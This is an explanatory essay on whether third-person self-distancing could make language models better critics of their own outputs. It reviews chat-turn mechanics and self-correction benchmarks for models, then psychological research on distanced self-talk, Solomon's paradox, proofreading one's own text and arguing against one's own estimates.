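# Whether self-distancing makes language models better critics of their own outputs

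## The question and what is needed to follow it

Self-distancing is the practice of taking an observer's view of one's own situation instead of reliving it from the inside. Psychologists have studied it mainly as a way to handle distress and personal conflict. In one form, called distanced self-talk, people change only their language, thinking about themselves by name or as "you", "he" or "she" instead of "I". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now review much of their own work, and a prompt can refer to that work as the model's own or as anybody's. It therefore matters in practice whether the same change of viewpoint makes a model better at finding and fixing its own faults.

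Suppose a developer asks a model for a Python function that returns the last n lines of a file. The model writes one that reads the file into a list called `lines` and returns `lines[-n:]`. This works for every positive n but fails for zero, because Python treats −0 as 0 and returns the whole file. The developer asks, "Is your code correct?", and the model replies that it is. The developer then asks, "Is this code correct?", changing only one word. If the model now finds the fault, the new wording may have had the same effect on it that third-person thinking has on people. But the developer also asked twice, which hints that something is wrong. A fair comparison needs two copies of the conversation, identical up to the question, with one wording in each.

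### What a model has of its own earlier text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces text by predicting one token after another. Chat works the same way. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, explains that software turns the list of messages into a single sequence and often adds control tokens that mark who is speaking. The part marked as the user's is called a user turn, and the part marked as the model's is called an assistant turn. The context is everything the model can read when it writes the next token. When the developer asks about the function, the model reads the function in its context, inside an assistant turn.

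The model may not have written the text in a turn marked as the assistant's. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers building on its Claude models, the interface keeps no memory between requests by default, so the programmer's software sends the full conversation each time. Earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". A researcher can type a faulty function, mark it as an assistant turn and ask the model to review "its" code. The model runs the same computation over those tokens as over tokens it generated itself. A person rereading an essay may remember writing it and which parts were difficult, but the model has only the text and the marker.

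That description needs some qualifying for current models, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can stay in the context. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists the models that keep reasoning from all earlier turns by default, including Claude Opus 4.5 and every later Opus model; older models kept only the reasoning from the turn in progress. OpenAI also lets programmers give some of its models their reasoning from earlier turns. A model that reviews its function may therefore have a record of the reasoning that led to `lines[-n:]`, although that record is still text in the context.

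The wording of a text also gives evidence of its author. A model assigns a probability to every token it reads, and its own writing consists largely of tokens it finds likely. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that models trained as chat assistants respond to the difference between their own writing and other text, even outside the assistant turn. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that some models have a limited ability to recall earlier internal states and distinguish them from text in the input. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of models' cognitive abilities, calls a model's recognition of its own writing "amnesic authorship attribution", meaning that the model infers authorship from regularities in the text without remembering having written it. So a developer who deletes the word "your" may leave the model with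 plenty of other evidence about whose code it is.

### Critique, correction and how to score them

A self-critique is a model's assessment of its own output, such as the reply "yes, it is correct" in the example. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without new evidence, tools or outside feedback. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined the term in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* because earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model in the example would correct itself intrinsically if it reread its function, noticed the problem with zero and rewrote the line. Running the function on a test file and seeing the wrong output would count as outside feedback.

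Self-correction often has three stages, which *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls initial response generation, feedback and refinement. When one model performs all three, the feedback stage is self-critique. The model can fail to notice a fault, or notice it and fail to fix it. Revision can also make a correct answer wrong, so researchers need to measure how often that happens (the harm rate) as well as how often revision corrects a wrong answer (the recovery rate).

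The terms on-policy and off-policy come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. For a language model, the action is the next token. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) calls a judgment on-policy when the model assesses something it generated during the current interaction, and off-policy when it assesses a fixed text from elsewhere. For example, a model's verdict on a function it has just written is on-policy, but its verdict on a function that a researcher pasted in from another model is off-policy, even if the pasted function sits in an assistant turn.

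Experimenters have reasons to use both planted and natural errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) plants the same error, such as answering 3 to 1 + 1, in the assistant turn in one version and in the user turn in the other, and keeps everything else identical. Natural errors don't allow as clean a comparison, because an error in the model's own finished answer is one the model did not correct there. However, the model never made the planted error, so it may not process it as it would its own mistake. Planting errors has also become harder, because Tsui's method requires the model to continue an assistant turn that already contains the error, and Anthropic allows this only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models. Researchers can still put an error into a completed assistant turn and follow it with a question from the user.

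Many reviews end in a score, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate good work from bad. It is the chance that a random good item scores higher than a random bad one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a model rates four functions out of 10, giving 9 and 6 to the two that pass their tests and 7 and 3 to the two that fail. The passing function scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a passing and a failing function, so the AUROC is 0.75. Adding a point to every rating would leave it at 0.75, but raising only the failing functions' ratings, to 8 and 7, would lower it to 0.5. AUROC is useful here because leniency towards faulty work can lower it, while equal leniency towards all work does not change it.

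### What "distance" could mean for a model

The developer in the example changed one word. Developers and researchers also use larger interventions to separate a model from its work, and these change quite different things.

| Kind of distance | What changes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The pronoun, the name or the authorship label, which is a statement in the prompt of who wrote the text | "Is this code correct?" or "Another model wrote this code" |
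| Assigned role | The character that the prompt tells the model to adopt | "You are a strict code reviewer" |
| Turn | The marker in front of the text | The function stands in the user turn |
| Fresh session | The context, which no longer holds the exchange that produced the work | A new conversation contains only the function and the question |
| Different model | The reviewer | A second model reads the function |

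Of the interventions on models, only changing the wording or assigning a role resembles the self-distancing techniques psychologists use. *CyberSelf* (2026), a virtual-reality project built on self-distancing, summarises the human techniques as adopting a distanced perspective on an experience, or referring to oneself by name or with third-person pronouns. People who do this keep their memories and know throughout that the problem is theirs. A new pronoun or role leaves a model in a similar position, because the rest of its context is unchanged. The other interventions have different human counterparts. Moving the function into the user turn is closer to an experimenter deceiving people by handing them their own answer as if somebody else had given it. Using a fresh session is like asking a reviewer who has forgotten writing the code, and using a different model is like asking a colleague.

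Several of these changes often happen together. A developer who opens a new conversation, pastes in the function and asks "Is this code correct?" has changed the wording, the turn and the session at once. Khullar and colleagues compare a prompt about "a proposed code patch" in a new context with a prompt in which the model writes a patch and then rates "your patch". The results could differ because of the pronoun or the context, so they also test statements of authorship separately. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a Claude model can read the stored reasoning of only certain other models, so replacing the model partway through a conversation can also mean that the new model sees the code but not the reasoning behind it.

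Some developers already act on the idea that a model needs distance from its work. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding tool Claude Code, recommends code review in a fresh context because the model "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". This advice is about using a new session, so it could be sound even if changing "your" to "this" in the prompt had no effect.

### The transfer argument

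The case for expecting self-distancing to work on models has five premises:

1. People reason better about their own problems when they take an observer's view.
2. The benefit extends to finding errors in one's own work.
3. Models leave standing errors that they could correct.
4. They do so because the work is their own.
5. Third-person wording removes that cause.

Therefore self-distancing makes models better self-critics.

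The conclusion logically depends only on the premises about models. If a model overlooks correctable errors because the work is its own, and third-person wording removes that cause, the wording will help whether or not the same is true of people. The human evidence gives us reason to suspect this pattern in models, because they learn from text that people wrote. If premise 1 or 2 is false, the idea loses much of its motivation. If premise 3, 4 or 5 is false, the proposed mechanism fails, and third-person wording could help only in some other way.

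Premise 1 would be false if people who considered their own conflicts as observers reasoned no better than people who stayed immersed in them. Here, "better" means scoring higher on psychologists' measures of wise reasoning, which includes recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, other people's perspectives, and the possibility of compromise and change. People tend to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own, a tendency called Solomon's paradox. This makes the premise plausible but doesn't prove it, because other people's problems might be easier for reasons unrelated to viewpoint.

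We can test whether the function handles zero, but a quarrel with a friend has no correct answer to check against. Premise 2 would fail if self-distancing helped people see the friend's side but did not make them better at spotting mistakes in their own proofs, essays or programs. The most direct test would be to have people check their own work for known errors, giving some of them first-person instructions and others third-person ones.

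Premise 3 depends on the word "could". Tsui distinguishes a model that lacks the knowledge to correct an error from one that has the knowledge but does not use it. Suppose a model misses the case of zero in its own function, and misses it again when it gets the function from a stranger in a fresh session, with an instruction to look for faults. Distance would not help, because the model needs better knowledge of Python or a test to run. If nearly all uncorrected errors were of this kind, the premise would be false.

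When a model misses an error in its own work that it catches elsewhere, authorship may not be the reason. The text's position could explain the difference instead, since a model may have learned to continue from an assistant turn and scrutinise a user turn. The marker in Tsui's design indicates both position and apparent authorship, so Tsui limits the claims to conversational role. The surrounding context could also explain the difference, because the reasoning that produced `lines[-n:]` is still there and may lead the model to the same conclusion again. Premise 4 would be false if models were just as lenient towards someone else's text in the same position and context.

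Premise 5 could fail even if the other four hold. The third-person question "Is this code correct?" leaves the function in the assistant turn, perhaps with the model's reasoning beside it, so the model may still treat the function as its own. The new wording could also change the verdict without improving it. A model that answers "no" more readily will catch more faulty functions but also reject more sound ones, and its AUROC may not change. The premise holds only if third-person wording increases the share of faults the model finds in its own work without a matching rise in false alarms.

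## What self-distancing changes in people's reasoning

Premise 1 is the claim that people reason better about their own problems when they take an observer's view. Ethan Kross of the University of Michigan, Igor Grossmann of the University of Waterloo, and their colleagues ran most of the experiments behind it. Some measured how people felt and performed under stress. The ones that test the premise scored how people reasoned about conflicts with partners, friends and relatives.

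### Self-talk under social stress

Kross, Bruehlman-Senecal and colleagues (2014), in *Self-talk as a regulatory mechanism*, reported seven studies of distanced self-talk with 585 participants in total. In the first two, people who reflected on themselves using their own name and pronouns other than "I" took a more distanced view. In the next two, participants had to make a good first impression or speak in public. Raters judged that those who used distanced self-talk performed better at both tasks. They also felt less distress, and brooded less after the speech about how it had gone.

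In two further studies, people who used distanced self-talk saw upcoming stressful events more as challenges and less as threats. The last study, a meta-analysis, found that the effects did not depend on how socially anxious people generally were.

Judges of the five-minute speech gave the distanced speakers 3.6 on a combined five-point scale and the others 3.2, according to *When You’re Preparing for a Task, Say “You Can Do It”* (2019), a short summary on a management blog. These ratings are stronger evidence than self-reports because they don't depend on what the speakers thought of themselves. But a calmer speaker may deliver the same speech better without having reasoned any differently about it.

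Later work supports the effect on emotion. *Does distanced self-talk facilitate emotion regulation* describes two large experiments in which distanced self-talk reduced people's emotional reactions to both mild and intense negative experiences. It seems to help less with physical pain. In *Pain From a Distance*, Gunnarsson and Agerström (2024) gave 292 people a cold pressor test, a standard way of causing pain with cold, and found few significant differences between third-person self-talk and the other conditions. In *The effect of second-person self-talk on performance and motivation in Japanese individuals*, people who addressed themselves as "you" before a task performed no better and were no more motivated than people who used "I" or no pronoun.

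### Solomon's paradox and how far distance closes it

Solomon's paradox is that people reason more wisely about a friend's problem than about their own. If distance explains this, people should reason more wisely about their own problem when they view it from further away. Grossmann and Kross tested both the paradox and this prediction in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), which reports three experiments with 693 participants.

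The first experiment tested only whether the gap exists. The researchers asked 52 of 104 students in romantic relationships to imagine that their partner had admitted to having sex with a close friend of theirs, and the other half to imagine this happening to their best friend. After thinking about how the relationship would develop, the students rated how important it was to learn more about the circumstances and to look for a compromise, and how much they had considered the other people's perspectives. They also described the outcomes they could foresee, and judges counted these without knowing which version each student had imagined.

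Grossmann and Kross combined the answers into a single wise-reasoning score with an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Students who thought about their friend's relationship averaged 0.49, and those who thought about their own averaged −0.51, a large gap of about one standard deviation.

The second experiment added the change of viewpoint. The researchers gave 120 students the same scenario and told some of them to think in the first person, asking "Why am I feeling this way?" The others used a name and third-person pronouns, either for themselves or for their friend. Frank and MacDonald (2018), in *Report Details*, re-analysed the data from this experiment and gave the average scores for the four groups:

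| | Own problem | Friend's problem |
|---|---|---|
| First-person thinking | −0.58 | 0.20 |
| Third-person thinking | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Students who considered their own problem in the first person scored about 0.85 lower than those who considered a friend's problem in either the first or third person. Students who considered their own problem in the third person scored 0.73 higher than the first group, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The groups were small, however, with only 26 students considering their own problem in the third person. Frank and MacDonald confirmed that the published statistics follow from the data, although they could reproduce some values only with the original team's software and code. They tested no new participants, so their check is not a replication.

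For the third experiment, Grossmann and Kross recruited 469 adults online, 267 of them aged 20 to 40 and 202 aged 60 to 80, and changed the scenario to a betrayal involving friends or family. Self-distancing helped again, but switching from first-person to third-person thinking about one's own problem accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 6% in the second experiment. People who distanced themselves still scored slightly lower than people who thought about someone else's problem, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .071). Older people reasoned no more wisely than younger people about their own problems, and self-distancing helped both groups about equally.

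The claim in the paper's subtitle that self-distancing "eliminates" the asymmetry is too strong for these results. When Grossmann and Kross pooled the second and third experiments, they estimated the remaining gap at d = 0.15. (The statistic d is the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.98 to 1.28, so the data are compatible with no gap or a very large one. The experiments better support the more modest claim that people scored higher on their own problem when they thought about it in the third person.

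### Training with a diary

Imagined infidelity is somewhat removed from daily life, and telling people to think in the third person might have no effect once the experimenter stops. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) addressed both problems by having people keep diaries about real events.

In the first study, 149 Canadian adults, most of them students, were asked to write every day for four weeks about a social experience such as an argument or a celebration. Half wrote in the first person, and the other half used their own names, so someone called Chris would write "Chris thinks" and "Chris feels". A week before and a week after the diary period, everyone wrote about a recent conflict in the laboratory, with no instruction about pronouns. Two raters who did not know which training each person had received scored these texts for five themes: intellectual humility,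 recognition of change, other people's perspectives, the search for compromise and the search for a resolution. A theme scored 1 if the writer never mentioned it and 5 if the writer mentioned it several times and discussed at least two of those instances in depth.

The distanced group's score rose by 0.13 points and the first-person group's by 0.02, a significant difference (p = .007). Humility, perspectives and resolution improved, while recognition of change and compromise did not. Yet the two groups' scores after the training did not differ significantly (p = .32). Judging from these figures, the distanced group started slightly below the other and finished slightly above it, so its lower starting point may explain part of its larger gain.

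The second study was larger and gives a clearer result. It ran online for one week with 406 Americans and Canadians, and it included a third group that kept a diary without any instruction about pronouns. Afterwards, the distanced group scored significantly higher than each of the other two, though the difference was small (r = .08, or a d of about 0.16). All three groups improved, by 0.31 points with distancing, 0.16 with first-person writing and 0.13 with no instruction, so people who had not practised distancing gained roughly half as much as those who had. Everyone in the study kept a diary, so the writing itself may have helped, or people may have done better because it was their second time.

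Grossmann and colleagues describe the effects as small to moderate and say that confidence in them "awaits independent replication". They tested only interpersonal conflicts and note that the training may not carry over to other matters, such as financial decisions.

### The gap in later studies

Later research has found that Solomon's paradox is smaller than it first appeared. In *Do bystanders always see more than the players*, Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023) combined 20 samples from six publications and found an average gap of d = 0.317 (95% CI 0.209 to 0.424). The average was 0.475 in samples of fewer than 100 people and 0.222 in larger ones. This pattern often appears when small studies are published only if they find an effect. Lin and colleagues had too few studies to test for publication bias, so the true gap may be closer to 0.222.

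The results also depend on how wisdom is measured. Studies that used questions like Grossmann and Kross's averaged 0.610, while those that used a newer questionnaire, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, averaged 0.225.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, used the newer scale in three studies with 1,168 people, asking them about real conflicts in their own lives or a close friend's. In the first two studies, Americans scored 0.16 and 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale when they considered a friend's conflict than when they considered their own. Chinese participants scored 0.05 and 0.03 points higher, and neither difference was significant. One explanation is that a close friend's troubles feel less distant in a culture where people include those close to them in their sense of self. The evidence that the countries differ is weak, though, because the first study's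 direct test of the difference was not significant (p = .33).

These results concern the gap between how people reason about their own problems and how they reason about other people's, but they do not show that third-person language closes it. The evidence that it does still comes mainly from Grossmann, Kross and their collaborators, and their larger studies found smaller effects.

### Why distance might help

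Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why self-distancing helps, but these are hard to separate because a change of viewpoint can affect several things at once. After a quarrel, someone named Chris who asks "Why is Chris angry?" instead of "Why am I angry?" may become calmer, feel less defensive, see the quarrel in more general terms, and think more about the other person.

The explanation from calmness has the most evidence for its first step, that self-distancing calms people. Özlem Ayduk and Kross based their theory of self-distancing on a distinction that *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences* describes as between "hot" representations of an event, which trigger automatic reactions, and "cool" ones, which people can use to restrain those reactions. The experiments on stress fit this well. It is less clear that calming down makes people wiser. Grossmann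 and Kross note that older adults in earlier research reported less anger than younger adults after unpleasant encounters, yet the older adults in their own experiment reasoned no more wisely about their problems. They suggest that coping with emotion and reasoning wisely may be independent. The comparison is indirect, since age groups differ in many ways besides anger.

Self-distancing does not seem to work by making people try harder. MSUToday's *Talking to yourself in the third person* (2017) reports that researchers at Michigan State University measured effort-related brain activity and found no more of it during third-person self-talk than during first-person self-talk.

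Another explanation is that distance makes people think more abstractly, so they see the broad meaning of an event instead of its painful details. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* (2022) tested this with separate meta-analyses of experiments that manipulated distance and experiments that manipulated abstraction. A distant perspective weakened emotional experience by g = 0.52 (g is an effect size similar to d). Abstract thinking had a smaller effect on basic emotions (g = 0.2) and no reliable effect on self-conscious ones. If distance worked only by making people think abstractly, instructions to think abstractly should have had about as large an effect.

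Kross and Ayduk argued that people who step back from an event spend less time recounting it and more time reconstruing it, which means finding a new way to understand it. In an experiment reported in *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, distanced participants did feel further from the event (d = 0.50), but they reconstrued it no more than immersed participants did and recounted it slightly more.

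If self-distancing works by lowering ego-involvement, that would explain why people reason worse about their own problems than about other people's. Grossmann and colleagues found some support for this in their first diary study. After the training, people in the distanced group used more words like "us" relative to words like "me", and this shift accounted statistically for about 14% of their growth in wise reasoning. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon’s Paradox*, found the same gap among 399 people and linked it to differences in positive mood and self-transcendence, a state in which people look beyond their own concerns. Both analyses are correlational, so the shift in focus or mood could accompany wiser reasoning without causing it.

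On the ego-involvement account, third-person language helps by loosening people's attachment to their own side, so it should do little for a friend's problem. In Grossmann and Kross's second experiment, it raised scores on a friend's problem by only 0.15. But in the third and larger experiment, it helped with other people's problems at least as much as with people's own, which fits the account badly. Grossmann and Kross found this extra benefit mainly among younger adults and suggest that younger people have looser friendships.

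The other result comes from Cheng and colleagues, who asked some of their Chinese participants to recall an experience of awe, an emotion that draws attention away from the self. Without awe, average scores were about the same for friends' conflicts (4.02) and people's own (4.05). With awe, scores for friends' conflicts rose to 4.16 and scores for people's own fell slightly to 3.97, although awe should have helped people most with their own conflicts.

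The diary studies found some of their clearest gains in how much people considered others' views, but distance can also have the opposite effect. In *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest* (Gainsburg, Sowden and colleagues, 2022), 774 people played the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Players who thought about the decision in the third person kept an average of $7.30 out of $10, compared with $6.78 for those who used the first person. The effect was small (d = 0.20, while the team had expected 0.50 based on earlier research), and the largest of the three experiments found almost no effect. In the experiment where players wrote down their thoughts, the distanced players wrote less about the other person and about moral principles.

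Gainsburg and colleagues suggest that distance helps people do whatever is rational in the situation. This would reconcile their dictator game result with an earlier study by other researchers, in which distanced self-talk was associated with more cooperation in a public goods game, where players' contributions grow and everyone shares the proceeds. But the same explanation would also have fitted the opposite result in the dictator game if the researchers had counted fairness as the rational choice. The dictator game experiment does show that taking an observer's view does not automatically make people more considerate of others.

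No single explanation covers all of this. The best evidence is that self-distancing affects emotion in a way that abstraction alone does not. How that would lead to wiser reasoning is still largely unexplained.

### Whether wiser reasoning is more accurate

Even a large and well-understood effect on wise reasoning would not show that people reach better conclusions. Suppose a woman learns that her partner has been unfaithful and decides at once that he will do it again and that she should leave. She gets a low score because she sees one likely outcome, wants no compromise and feels no need for more information, but she may be right about him. Another woman imagines four possible futures, considers everyone's feelings and decides to stay. She gets a high score whatever her partner does next. For one item in their second experiment, Grossmann and Kross asked people how far they agreed that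 the well-being of a relationship should generally come before personal interests. They counted agreement as wise, although many people would dispute that in a case of infidelity.

Grossmann and Kross also asked participants how certain they were of their statements. They counted uncertainty towards wisdom, as a sign that people recognised the limits of their knowledge, though it is only a virtue in someone who is likely to be wrong. In the third experiment, uncertainty had no appreciable positive relationship with the other items, and the researchers dropped it from the score. People who said they wanted more information, or who considered other perspectives, were therefore not noticeably less certain of their statements.

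One of the newer questionnaire's five themes is viewing the conflict as an outsider would, with items such as imagining oneself as an observer. If a test of self-distancing used the full scale, people would score higher just for following the instructions to distance themselves. The 2014 experiments and the diary studies avoid this problem because their scores exclude that theme.

*How to give ourselves advice as good as we give others* (2014), a University of Michigan press release about Grossmann and Kross's experiments, has a title that overstates what they measured. Nobody followed up on the advice or checked whether it was good.

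Bremner's doctoral dissertation, *Self-Distancing and Human Reflection* (2013), which Kross supervised, comes closer to measuring accuracy. Bremner studied the correspondence bias, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character or attitudes when the situation explains it better. Participants read an essay in favour of Barack Obama, learned that the writer had been told which side to take, and rated the writer's real attitude from −4 (against Obama) to 4 (for him). People tend to rate such writers as strongly in favour, even though an assigned position is little evidence of what the writer believes.

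Before giving a rating, some participants wrote about their thoughts in the third person. In the first experiment, their ratings averaged 1.63, compared with 2.80 in the other groups. Bremner reports an effect size of d = 1.07, although the averages and standard deviations in the dissertation give a value nearer 0.7. In a second, much larger experiment, which also included second-person writing, the effect fell to 0.29, and Bremner considers that figure closer to the truth.

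Bremner's result is evidence that distance can affect judgment as well as tone. But it does not show that the distanced participants were more accurate, because the experiment compared their ratings with what a reasonable person should infer rather than with the writer's actual opinion. Anything that pulled ratings towards the middle would have looked like an improvement. The participants also wrote before they gave their rating, so they never had to find fault with an answer they had already settled on.

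Defenders of wise reasoning can reply that personal conflicts have no set of correct answers, so researchers have to look at how people approach them, and it is reasonable to prefer an approach that allows for ignorance and for other people's interests. In the University of Waterloo's *New research shows we can train ourselves to be wise*, Grossmann says there is "no universal answer" because the right recommendation may depend on the context, and that wise reasoning may help people see which recommendation fits. Grossmann and colleagues add that wise reasoning predicts well-being and helpful behaviour towards others in a way that general cognitive ability does not. If so, the score measures something valuable beyond the psychologists' own taste in arguments.

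This is a fair defence of the measure for the problems it was designed for. The evidence on that measure supports premise 1. People who take an observer's view of a conflict reason, on average, with somewhat more humility and attention to different perspectives. The defence does not apply to premise 2, which concerns errors that people can check.

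## What helps people find errors in their own work

Premise 2 is that an observer's view also helps people find errors in their own work. Suppose Chris has written a proof and needs to check it. A friend could hand it back and claim that a classmate wrote it, and Chris might believe this. Chris could also read the proof while pretending to be a critical classmate, despite knowing who really wrote it. Or Chris could use distanced self-talk and ask "Where did Chris go wrong?" instead of "Where did I go wrong?"

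People checking their own proof might falsely believe that someone else wrote it, pretend that someone else did, or speak about themselves in the third person. These are easy to confuse because each seems to put some distance between people and their work, but only the false belief removes their knowledge of having written the proof. The false belief also has the best evidence for improving error detection, although the main experiments changed more than people's beliefs about authorship.

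### Believing that someone else wrote it

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tricked people into judging their own arguments as someone else's. Participants solved five short logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their answer. The reminder was true for every problem except the fourth, where it was false and the answer and explanation attributed to someone else were the participant's own.

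Suppose a participant had chosen B on that problem and the right answer was D. The screen now showed D as her answer and B as someone else's, with her own explanation of B attributed to that other person. If she stayed with D, she was rejecting her own argument. If a participant had correctly chosen D, the screen showed the most common wrong answer as hers and attributed her argument for D to someone else.

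At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it. They excluded everyone who said yes from the analysis, although most of these people could not say which problem it involved.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument, among the rest | 56% | 58% |
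| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

People who missed the switch therefore rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones. Rejecting a bad argument left them with the right answer, and rejecting a good one left them with a wrong answer, so the last two rows of the table work like a recovery rate and a harm rate. The share of right answers on the switched problem rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second. But the harm rate was high enough that, at the same rates, a group that started with more than about 62% of its answers right would have ended up with fewer right answers.

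The second experiment added an initial step in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. On the problem that the researchers later switched, people who missed the switch changed 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones at this stage. If we treat changing or rejecting an answer as a two-valued score, the AUROC was about 0.48 while people wrote their arguments and 0.63 when they met the arguments again as someone else's. Practice is unlikely to explain the difference, since people did no better when they saw the problems a second time.

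The experiments did not include a group of people who reviewed their own finished arguments knowing they had written them. Writing an argument is a different task from judging one, and people may be worse at criticizing their arguments while writing them than when rereading them.

The false reminder also made people disagree with the argument. The participant who had chosen B now thought she had chosen D, so an argument for B contradicted what she took to be her own view. Trouche and colleagues expected this disagreement to matter, citing earlier research in which people examined arguments superficially when they agreed with the conclusion. They describe the asymmetry as being between agreeing and disagreeing as much as between oneself and others. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a related test in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly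 distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments. That fits the view that disagreement matters more than authorship, although even a trusted source is someone else.

The trick also gave a large hint to participants who had answered wrongly. They saw the correct answer presented as their own, so they only had to prefer it to their original answer. Chris, however, has no correct proof to compare with the faulty one.

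Another problem is that the analysis kept only people who did not notice the trick. In the first experiment, 64% of people who had answered the switched problem correctly said they noticed it, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the experiments, suggests that some of those who remained may have been paying little attention to the problems or to their own answers. People who forget an answer within minutes were probably not very attached to it, so they may not behave like an author defending a proof.

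Even so, the experiments are the best support for premise 2. People could find faults in arguments they had thought good enough to write down a few minutes earlier, so their errors did not come only from a lack of logical ability. Some combination of a new author, a conflicting answer and a new task led them to use that ability.

### Knowing the text too well

Writers often say that their own mistakes are the hardest to see, and one experiment supports this. Psychologists asked people to spend 30 minutes writing an essay about student life and, 20 minutes later, to proofread essays, some their own and some other people's. Participants found fewer slips, such as "student like" for "student life", in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others.

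The researchers also found that people caught more errors in someone else's essay if they first read an error-free copy, so some familiarity with a text is useful. After repeating the experiment with a two-week gap between writing and proofreading, they concluded that people probably have trouble proofreading their own writing because they are extremely familiar with it, and that having written it plays no special part. A writer who knows exactly what comes next can read the intended word instead of the one on the page.

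If people miss errors because they know the text too well, anything that makes it less familiar should help, such as putting it away until the memory fades. Switching from "I" to one's own name should do little, because the writer knows the wording equally well either way. But familiarity is a less natural explanation for the logic problems, because someone can read every word of a bad argument correctly and still accept it.

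In a later experiment, a computer program altered function words, the small grammatical words such as "of" and "to", in passages that participants had written and in passages by others. The results favoured the idea that knowing a text well helps people notice errors they did not make. An inserted error may clash with what the writer remembers, but an error that comes from the writer's own mistaken belief fits the rest of the text. A test with planted errors could therefore overstate how well people critique their own work.

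### Pretending to disagree with oneself

Most of the experiments in which people only pretended to take another view asked them to estimate unknown quantities, where researchers can measure exactly how far each answer is from the truth.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. They then told half of the students to "assume that your first estimate is off the mark", think of reasons why, and make a second estimate from this new perspective. The other half simply estimated again. Herzog and Hertwig then averaged each student's two estimates.

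Averaging helps most when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 100, estimates of 110 and 120 average 115, which is no better than picking one at random. Estimates of 110 and 80 average 95, which is closer than either. As hoped, students who argued against themselves more often made a second estimate on the opposite side of the truth from their first, in 13.6% of cases compared with 7.9% for those who just guessed again. Averaging reduced their error by 4.1% on the main measure, compared with 0.3% for a plain second guess and 7.1% for averaging with another student's estimate.

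The gain came from combining the two estimates. The second estimates of the students who argued against themselves were not reliably more accurate than their first. This limits what we can conclude about self-correction, where the new answer replaces the old one. We also can't average two versions of a proof as we can two dates.

The advantage over a plain second guess is also in dispute. White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that students who simply guessed again repeated their first estimate exactly in 20% of cases, compared with under 1% for students given the special instruction. Each repetition counts as a gain of zero, and Herzog and Hertwig had scored each student by the median gain, which was zero for 29 of the 51 students without the instruction. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's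 median error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups. They suggest that people may have some sense of when they cannot improve on an answer. Replying in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accepted that the advantage depends on the measure, but argued that reluctance to change one's mind is a psychological fact that a measure of accuracy may properly reflect.

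Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates*, used an instruction closer to taking an observer's view. They asked people to make an estimate, then make a second one as someone they often disagree with would. Across five experiments with 6,425 adults, averaging the two estimates was more accurate than averaging two ordinary guesses. Taking the perspective of a friend they usually agree with did about as well as simply guessing again, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’*. Disagreement again seems to have produced the benefit, since taking another person's viewpoint was not enough by itself.

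This finding was disputed too. *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, a commentary on the experiments, objects that the analysis did not allow the effect of the instruction to vary from question to question. When that variation was included, the benefit looked illusory. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* then reported three new experiments with 2,884 people, in which the instruction helped on difficult questions but did harm on easier ones.

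Herzog and Hertwig's arithmetic may explain this. If the truth is 100 and the first estimate is 110, averaging it with any second estimate between 70 and 110 gives a result closer to the truth. If the first estimate is 102, the second must fall between 94 and 102. The better the first answer, the easier it is to make it worse by arguing against it. An instruction to assume the proof is wrong will therefore help Chris most when the proof is wrong, which Chris does not know in advance.

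*From inner diversity to outer crowds*, a recent reanalysis, measures how far a whole group's average estimate is from the truth, so it does not directly measure individual improvement. On that measure, telling people to argue against their first estimates made their second estimates worse. Having them answer from a disagreeing perspective improved estimates on some questions and worsened them on others, with no gain on average.

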